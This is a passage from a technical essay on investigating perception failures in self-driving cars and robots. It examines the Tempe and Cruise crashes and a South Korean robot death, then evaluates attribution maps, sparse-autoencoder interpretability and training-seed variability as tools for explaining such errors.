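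Perception is not on this list, but the NTSB did find that Uber had not adequately managed the known limitations of its system, including the system's inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path. The NTSB thus treated such errors as expected in a system under development, and asked why nothing else had prevented the harm.

The reason the labels were wrong is less clear. The system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that it was not designed to account for jaywalkers. That may explain why the label "pedestrian" never appeared, but not why the label kept switching between "vehicle" and "other". A person walking beside a bicycle has some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist, which may have contributed,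 but the report includes no test of this.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version detected and correctly classified the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. If Uber's simulation of its own software was accurate, the sensors had collected enough information and the failure was in the processing. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, but it also included many other changes, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

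The sequence of labels, paths and speeds is therefore known. It is an inference, though a strong one, that keeping the tracking history would have produced a correct path in time. The *Vehicle Automation Report* gives no confidence scores and doesn't describe how Uber trained its perception models, so readers can't use it to trace the wrong labels any further.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an unoccupied driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, stopped, then moved off again with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

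Most of what is public comes from a file that Cruise (2024) submitted to California's utilities commission. It contains a law firm's report and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents. These are the main events, in seconds before (−) and after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

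| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, and afterwards tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
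| −0.3 | Last correct "pedestrian" label |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | Impact, which the software takes for a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

At first, the car perceived the pedestrian well, tracking her for half a minute and labelling her correctly. While she was walking across its lane, it accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. That prediction was right, but Koopman argues that accelerating may have broken a Californian rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not consider that possibility when planning the car's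 route.

The system lost track of the pedestrian less than a second after the Nissan struck her. A person tumbling over the bonnet and roof of a car looks very different from one walking across a street, so distribution shift could explain the failure, but the public documents don't establish that. A person who disappears from the detector's output is probably still nearby. Koopman calls the problem a "vanishing pedestrian" and argues that the system should not have dropped someone who had just been hit a few metres away.

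The Cruise car's software detected that something occupied the space ahead and braked without needing to label it correctly, but the detection came too late to slow the car by more than 1 km/h before the impact. After a collision, the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The system in Tempe, by contrast, had assumed that an unknown object was stationary and usually harmless.

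### Could the Cruise car have avoided her?

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided all contact if it had issued a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The pedestrian landed in its lane at that moment, so a car reacting only to her landing would have had to recognise her instantly to avoid her. Exponent estimated that a person needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

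But the Nissan had struck her 2.1 seconds before that deadline. Exponent also says the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It excuses the car for being no faster than a human driver, although the industry advertises fast reactions as one of the main advantages. Exponent acknowledges that braking after the deadline could still have made the impact less severe, but it did not calculate by how much.

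### A front impact taken for a side impact

The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the Cruise software either made an emergency stop or moved the car to the outermost lane, out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software determined from the object's tracked position just before the impact.

The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could hardly detect her. Only one leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and pulled the car over.

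A second error, in the map, also led the car to move. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have been treated as stopped in an acceptable place, but the map had the lane's edge wrong. According to Exponent, the car would apparently have stayed where it was if either the tracked position or the map had been correct. Instead, it stood still for a twentieth of a second and then set off before the remote assistance staff could intervene.

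Exponent explicitly rules out the intermittent labels as a cause of the dragging, because the software would have treated her as a pedestrian in any case. The error was about position, so a study of how often the model confused people with other objects would not have detected it, and better calibrated label scores would not have prevented it.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, so no person appeared in the information it was acting on. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a sign of a malfunction. Koopman cites the law firm's report that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

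### No fault, but a defect

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The parts worked and the programs ran as built, but the design may still have been inadequate. Koopman uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a system that does what its engineers built it to do but can't handle the situation. Both accidents fit that description, and a search for broken parts would have found nothing in either car.

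Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 950 vehicles and places the defect in the subsystem that detects collisions. The subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. After simulations and a review of past driving, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

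The tenfold range shows how little data there was on such a rare event. The estimate also covers only this failure, not how often the cars lost track of people in other circumstances.

The timing and speeds of the accident are well documented, and Exponent's explanation of the dragging is detailed and plausible. But Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law and policy, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Cruise says it redacted confidential business information.

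Long passages about the impact and its aftermath are blacked out, and the public version contains no confidence scores for the pedestrian, so outsiders can't check why the tracking failed. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the events as favourably as possible for Cruise, although his own analysis depends on them.

### The packing plant in South Korea

People can easily blame an accident on a robot's perception before anyone has established the cause, as a worker's death in South Korea shows. On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs such robots and was checking this one, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets.

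The first reports said that the robot had mistaken a South Korean worker for a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* attributed this to police, via the Yonhap news agency, and Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* did the same. As reported, this sounds like a clear case of misclassification.

Police gave a different account two days after the accident. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station said that the machine was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. Another police official, speaking anonymously, said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man approaching the robot with a box in his hands, which the official thought had probably triggered the machine.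 Kim adds in the Associated Press report *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine.

If the official was right, the sensor correctly detected a box and the robot did what it always did with boxes. The movement was deadly because nothing stopped the arm while a person was within reach, so a more accurate box detector would not have prevented the death.

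The later account isn't conclusive either, because it also came from police, partly from an unnamed official, while the investigation was still open. The man's death and his task at the plant are known, but the role of the box is inferred from the video. None of the four reports includes the kind of sensor the robot used or the outcome of the investigation, so the accident isn't evidence of how often trained perception models mistake people for objects.

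### Waymo and Tesla

Two later cases each involve a pattern of incidents rather than one accident. In December 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses.

The recall alone doesn't show that perception was at fault, because several different failures look the same from the outside. A car may pass a stopped bus because its detector missed the bus, or because it found the bus but missed the flashing lights or the extended stop sign. Or the car may have detected all of these correctly, but its planner applied the wrong rule or started the car moving too soon.

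In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the driver assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in which conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust reduced visibility. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian. As in Tempe, a driver is supposed to supervise the system at all times.

Perception errors are an obvious possible cause, because the system relies on cameras and the crashes happened in conditions that make camera images worse. But crashes in fog could also occur if the detector worked as well as the images allowed and the system failed to recognise that the images were too poor to rely on. The car might also have been going too fast for what it could detect, or the driver might not have been watching. The reasons for opening the inquiry don't establish which of these happened.

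In both cases, the most useful evidence would be a record of the perception model's output in the seconds before the incident and how the planner used it. The NTSB had such a record for Tempe. Unlike a list of incidents, it showed that the predicted path was wrong until it was too late for the car to stop.

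## Can explanation methods show what the network responded to?

The records from Tempe and San Francisco show when the software had a wrong label or position for the pedestrian, but not why the perception model produced it. "Why did it fail?" can mean at least four things. If a detector missed a person pushing a bicycle, the answers might be these:

| Question | Possible answer | Evidence needed |
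|---|---|---|
| Which component erred? | The detector output no box, and the planner worked as designed | A record of each component's output |
| Which part of the input mattered? | With the bicycle hidden, the detector finds the person | The sensor data and the model, to test altered inputs |
| What did the network compute? | It represented the wheels strongly and the person weakly | The values inside the network, and tests that change them |
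| What in training produced this? | Few training images showed people pushing bicycles | The training data, and often retrained models |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Accident investigators have mostly established which component erred. Explanation methods are meant to show which part of the input mattered or what the network computed. Tracing an error back to the training data requires other methods.

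### Attribution maps

An attribution map is a picture that marks which parts of an input are said to have influenced an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

where z_c is the logit for class c and x stands for the pixel values. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. The gradient describes only small changes. When a vest is so clearly visible that the logit has levelled off, the gradient there can be close to zero, even though removing the vest would lower the logit a great deal.

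Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the real one:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\bigl(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

SmoothGrad instead averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

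$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Here A^k_ij is the value of feature map k in grid cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.8 and −0.5. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 gets 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 gets −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the heatmap omits evidence against the class.

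These maps can't show whether a high confidence score is justified. As described earlier, multiplying all the logits by five can make a network far more confident. It also multiplies every gradient by five, but programs usually rescale a map to a fixed range before displaying it. The maps from before and after the change would then look identical, even though one network might be well calibrated and the other badly overconfident.

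Detectors need a different method because each output has a position as well as a label. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, found that Grad-CAM applied to the detector YOLOv3 highlighted all objects of similar categories instead of only the one being explained. Their own method, D-RISE, needs no access to the detector's internals. It works in four steps.

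1. Create about 5,000 random masks, each of which hides roughly half of the image in coarse patches.
2. Run the detector on every masked copy, keeping the candidate boxes that a threshold would normally remove.
3. In each copy, find the candidate most similar to the detection to be explained, and record the similarity.
4. Add up the masks, each weighted by its similarity. Regions that were visible when the detection survived come out bright.

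The similarity of a candidate j to the target t is a product of three numbers:

$$s = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\times\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\times O_j$$

where L is the position of the box, P the list of class scores and O_j the candidate's objectness score, if the detector computes one. A candidate with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 has s = 0.36. One low factor is enough to make the product low. D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor, so it suits an investigation better than a moving robot. The map is also an estimate. As *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes of RISE, the classifier method behind D-RISE, the reasoning is exact only for an infinite number of varied masks.

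To test D-RISE on errors with a known source, Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on photographs to which they had added a coloured dot at one corner of the box around every fire hydrant. When they later moved the dot, the detector detected a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE's map correctly marked the dot. In another image with a moved dot, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle, and the map marked the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top.

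### Missed objects

When a detector misses an object, it gives no output for that object to attribute. Gradient methods start from a number that the network computed for the object, and there may be no such number. The investigator must therefore supply the box and label that the detector should have produced. D-RISE allows this because its target does not have to come from the detector.

Petsiuk and colleagues describe a backpack that a detector missed. When they used the correct box as the target, the map highlighted the straps. They infer that the detector had found useful features and lost the object at a later stage, such as the removal of duplicate boxes. They suggest that if a map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the necessary features.

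Both inferences need further checks. The highlighted straps show that some candidate box resembled the target more closely when the straps were visible, but not why that candidate failed to become a detection. An engineer can find the reason more directly by listing the candidates before and after thresholding and duplicate removal. If no candidate overlaps the target in any masked copy, every weight is zero and the map is blank. This could happen because the detector never learned to recognise backpacks, or because this one was too dark or too small. The map also depends on which target is chosen, so a person pushing a bicycle may produce one map for "pedestrian" and another for "cyclist".

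When a detector misses an object, it is often most useful to know what hindered the detection. *BSED* (2023) describes a method that marks regions that hinder a detection as well as those that support it. The method uses the Shapley value, which is the average effect on the output of adding a region to various combinations of the other regions. With the true box as the target, negative values indicate regions that hindered the correct detection.

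### Tests with random weights and planted faults

A map that neatly outlines an object can look convincing even if it reveals little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network had learned.

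Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was randomised. Integrated Gradients maps still showed a recognisable outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network.

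Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what a handwritten zero looks like, but its Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images used. It combined several objects in each image and let only one of them determine the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation then marked the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful for some tasks. But passing doesn't show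 that a map is right, because the map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong region.

A harder test is whether maps reveal a planted fault. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then assigned 97% of empty backgrounds to the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. All 15 attribution methods gave weight to the background. Their maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to the map expected from such a network, where 1 means identical.

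The maps were much less useful for other faults. When the team gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked almost the same as the map from a network trained with the right label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Maps for pictures of clothing also looked much alike whether or not the network had learned to recognise clothing. An investigator therefore can't tell from a normal-looking map whether the network was trained on that kind of input.

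Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. They rejected the models with wrong training labels or random weights, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Many noticed that its maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended it.

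### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The testers in that study could see the sky in the pictures, but an engineer looking for the cause of a robot's error may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers of X-rays and dog photographs to rely on one of three shortcut features: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the feature only if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the associated class.

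The maps generally marked the tag in images that contained it, but gave no clear sign of a problem in images without it. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

The maps also often marked the tag on an X-ray even for models that did not rely on tags. This is a serious problem after an accident, when investigators may already suspect some striking object in the picture. They would need to compare the map with one from a model known to ignore that object.

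Two hundred people took part in a second rating study. The table gives their median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut. Lower ratings are better because the model was defective.

| What participants saw besides the predictions | Not told about shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
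| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people slightly more cautious, but only those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the model. TCAV scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts and argues that some may be effective.

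Maps are therefore most useful for checking a specific suspicion about something visible. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on an image that contains the suspected feature, for the class the feature is supposed to predict. For example, an engineer who wonders whether a detector recognises forklifts by their yellow warning lights could compute the map for the forklift class on an image that contains such a light. Average maps over many images can also suggest what to test. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that their detectors often used the area above a sink to detect it, then realised that the taps were outside the labelled boxes.

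### Disagreement and impossibility

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into this problem. The researchers then compared methods on an image classifier. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both hide patches of the image and fit a simple model to the results, ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels.

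In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle a disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. But methods that agree can still all be wrong, particularly if they hide patches in the same way.

There are also mathematical limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions φ_j of all features add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline:

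$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

Their theorem also requires the attribution method to be linear. If a model's output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own term alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

A pixel can have the same attribution in two models that respond differently when it changes. Let x be the pixel's brightness and the only input to each model, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.8. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises to 1.2 at x = 0.4 and then falls to 0.8 at x = 0.8. Both output 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the actual value, so completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 0.8 in both. But brightening the pixel a little raises A's output and lowers B's.

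Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any feature and any pair of local behaviours, provided that the class of models is rich enough, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose a user reads the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an image. In the worst case, the result is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which a coin flip also achieves. (Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers under each hypothesis.)

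The theorem covers every model in the class, including strange ones that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks trained on three image collections. They used explanation methods to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were all close to random guessing. These tests concerned single pixels, but an investigator is more likely to ask about a whole vest or bicycle. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes.

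*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about features that tend to occur together, such as orange vests and reflective strips. Two equally accurate models can differ in which of these features they rely on more. If engineers retrain and get the other model, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

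Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. This can take a lot of computation. By their formula, if the output can't change too abruptly, five runs have over a 90% chance of detecting a one per cent change in output caused by a single pixel. For ten pixels together, they estimate about 20,000 runs. An investigator who already suspects a few specific causes can use far fewer.

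### An orange vest beside orange crates

Suppose a warehouse robot's detector misses a worker in an orange vest standing beside orange crates in dim light. The manufacturer has kept the camera images and the exact model. Engineers recreate the scene and change one thing at a time. Suppose also that the logit for "person" starts at 1.5 and drops by 1 if the vest and the crates are both orange, and by 0.8 if the light is dim. The detector keeps boxes with a score of at least 0.5.

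| Scene | Logit | Score | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.3 | 0.43 | No |
| Yellow vest | 0.7 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Blue crates | 0.7 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Bright light | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |

Each change restores the detection. The vest is a cause in that the detector would have found the worker without it, but the same is true of the crates and the light. The miss required all three together. Dim light alone, for example, is not enough, since the detector still finds a worker in an orange vest beside blue crates.

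By the same test, some causes lie outside the image. The detector would have reported the worker if its threshold had been 0.4, and it might have if it had been trained on more images of orange clothing against orange backgrounds. Someone who reports that "the vest caused the miss" has picked one necessary condition out of several, probably because it was unusual or easy to change. A site manager might sensibly buy blue crates. The manufacturer can't control the colour of every customer's crates, so it has more use for the finding that the detector depends on contrast in poor light.

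The Shapley value divides the lost logit among the three conditions by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could be introduced. It assigns 0.5 to the vest, 0.5 to the crates and 0.8 to the light, which add up to the full loss of 1.8. The light gets the largest share, yet improving the light raises the score the least. The shares correctly divide the total loss, but an engineer choosing what to change needs the table.

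An attribution map would be even less informative. It might mark the vest, or mark the crates as a hindrance, but it could not isolate the effect of dim light, which changes every pixel rather than one region.

The experiment with altered scenes can also mislead, because the original score was only just below the threshold and almost any change might have raised it above. The engineers should also make changes that should not matter, such as different trousers or a slightly shifted camera. If those restore the detection just as often, the result for the vest means little. Editing the photograph instead of the real scene can introduce unnatural edges or colours that the detector may respond to.

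Even a careful experiment does not show what happened inside the network. The network may have failed to separate the vest from the crates, or it may have represented the worker clearly in an early layer and lost that information later.

### Looking inside the network

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for an input. Single activations are often hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, where a layer represents more patterns than it has activations, so each activation is part of several patterns.

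A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It rebuilds an activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions u_i, using as few of them as possible:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i$$

The strengths α_i can't be negative, b is a constant vector, and a larger λ leaves fewer directions active. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. A feature that is active on images of vests might be named "vest".

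In images, naming a feature after the place where it is active can mislead. The attention layers of a vision transformer mix information from the whole picture, so something elsewhere may have activated the feature. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for the image patches that drive each feature in the vision model CLIP, and often found them away from where the feature was active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. Inserting the patches they had identified into images restored the feature's activity better than inserting the patches where it was most active.

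*FailSAE* (2026) uses sparse features to predict when a vision-language model will be wrong, and compares the features active during correct and incorrect predictions. This comparison can show that the network's internal activity differs when it fails. Testing whether the difference matters requires an intervention, such as setting a feature to zero and checking whether the output changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders can produce features that look convincing but don't govern behaviour. It adds that failing to find a concept doesn't prove the network lacks it, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or dictionary size.

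*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) shows how internal analysis can narrow down the source of an error. Vision-language models that monitor building sites often report that a worker is in danger from an excavator when the worker is far away from it. The model may have failed to see the worker or the machine, failed to represent the distance between them, or represented the distance but given it too little weight. These failures produce the same wrong answer but need different remedies.

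Zhou made 355 pairs of images that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or far from it, and tested two models on them. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, could distinguish near from far with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.91 for InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen gave the near scene a higher danger score than the far one in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. Yet Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as dangerous, and InternVL classified all of them as dangerous.

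Zhou describes the danger score as

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

where r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, ε is random variation, and the model reports danger if S is above 0. With b = 1.5 and Δ = 1, a far worker scores 1.5 and a near one 2.5. The score moves in the right direction, but both scenes trigger an alarm. The large b came mainly from the worker and the excavator appearing together. When Zhou removed the worker from the images, Qwen's rate of danger reports dropped to 11%.

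A better camera would do little for this error, since the models already had the information about distance. Making Qwen's answer depend on its internal representation of distance raised the share of safe scenes it classified correctly from 36% to 58%, and Qwen missed no more dangerous scenes than before. This worked better than adjusting the cut-off, but Qwen still raised false alarms on 42% of safe scenes. Interventions on attention heads, neurons and activations did not remove the bias. Zhou therefore identified the type of failure but not a part of the network that one could repair. These errors were false alarms in constructed images, and a detector that misses a worker may fail quite differently.

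### Explanations of robot failures

Researchers have applied the same tools to the vision-language-action models that control some robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues found directions in the activations that correspond to ideas such as speed. They changed the movements of a physical robot arm by altering the activations along those directions. This shows that some internal directions affect what a robot does, but it does not explain an error.

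Other studies look at failures. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 task attempts and looked for features associated with success or failure. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes recovered over 99% of the information about what in the scene the model should act on. The paper concludes that the failures arose later, in the part of the network that produces the movement. A study of the camera images alone would have missed this. However, a probe shows only that the activations contain information, which the network may not use.

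The most direct attempt to explain robot failures is MIND, a method Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on three vision-language-action models and listed concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active and the name also holds on attempts not used to choose it.

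They also tested whether these features affect the models' actions. In the OpenVLA model, they held one motion feature at a high value and counted the steps in which the arm moved in the direction the feature's name predicted. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of these steps rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of equal strength had no such effect.

While the robot works, MIND compares the named features with their usual pattern in successful attempts and raises an alarm if they deviate. The alarm score is a weighted sum, so each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND reports an early decision to close if "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not. For the model π0.5, the named features separated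 failures from successes about as well as the full activations did (AUROC 0.991 versus 0.988), with half as many false alarms.

Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on a physical robot as well as in simulation, so internal analysis has described real robot failures in a laboratory. Whether it has explained them depends on what counts as an explanation. The contributions explain why the alarm went off, but not necessarily why the robot failed. Holding a motion feature at a high value shows that it can move the arm. To show that the feature caused a particular failure, researchers would have to correct it during that attempt and see whether the robot then succeeded. MIND also can't identify a cause that isn't on its list, and "orange vest against orange crates" would be on the list only if somebody had thought of it.

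None of these studies examines an accident in which a robot or vehicle hurt someone. To do that, investigators would have to rerun the exact version of the model on the raw sensor data and record its activations. The published reports on Tempe don't include what an outsider would need to do this.

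## Can an error be traced to the training data or to a recurring condition?

Even a reliable account of what a network responded to does not explain why it learned to respond that way. To find out, investigators can look for the training examples that led to an error, or collect many errors and look for a condition they share. Both approaches produce useful hypotheses, but confirming them usually takes further experiments.

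### Why there is no faulty line to find

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace an error to an instruction that somebody wrote. For example, Uber's test car discarded the pedestrian's tracking history because of a written rule, which Uber later changed. The wrong labels that triggered the rule probably came from a trained model, which contains no written instruction for when to label something a "vehicle" or "bicycle".

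Training starts from random weights θ₀ and changes them in a long series of small steps:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss on the few examples used at step t, and η is the step size. Each step changes most of the weights slightly, so the final value of almost any weight includes contributions from the whole dataset. Recording every update wouldn't separate these contributions, because each gradient depends on the weights produced by all the earlier steps. An image used at step 100 therefore influences what the network learns from every later image. Each output also depends on a large share of the weights, so adjusting weights by hand to correct one error would probably change many other outputs.

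### The same training data can produce different errors

Training also involves chance. A random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, determines the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the same procedure but different seeds. They tested the copies on ordinary test images, strongly degraded versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

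| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images but differed much more on pixelated ones, so their ordinary test scores gave little indication of which would be most accurate on damaged images. On ObjectNet their accuracy was again similar, but they made different errors. On average, a pair of networks gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Pretraining on a much larger dataset reduced these figures to 25% and 9%.

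D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on familiar test data. Such models can also differ in calibration. They trained ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in the random starting values of the final training stage. Two of the classifiers had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different calibration on a fifth. An engineer with test data from only the first four types could not have known which of the two to trust with the fifth.

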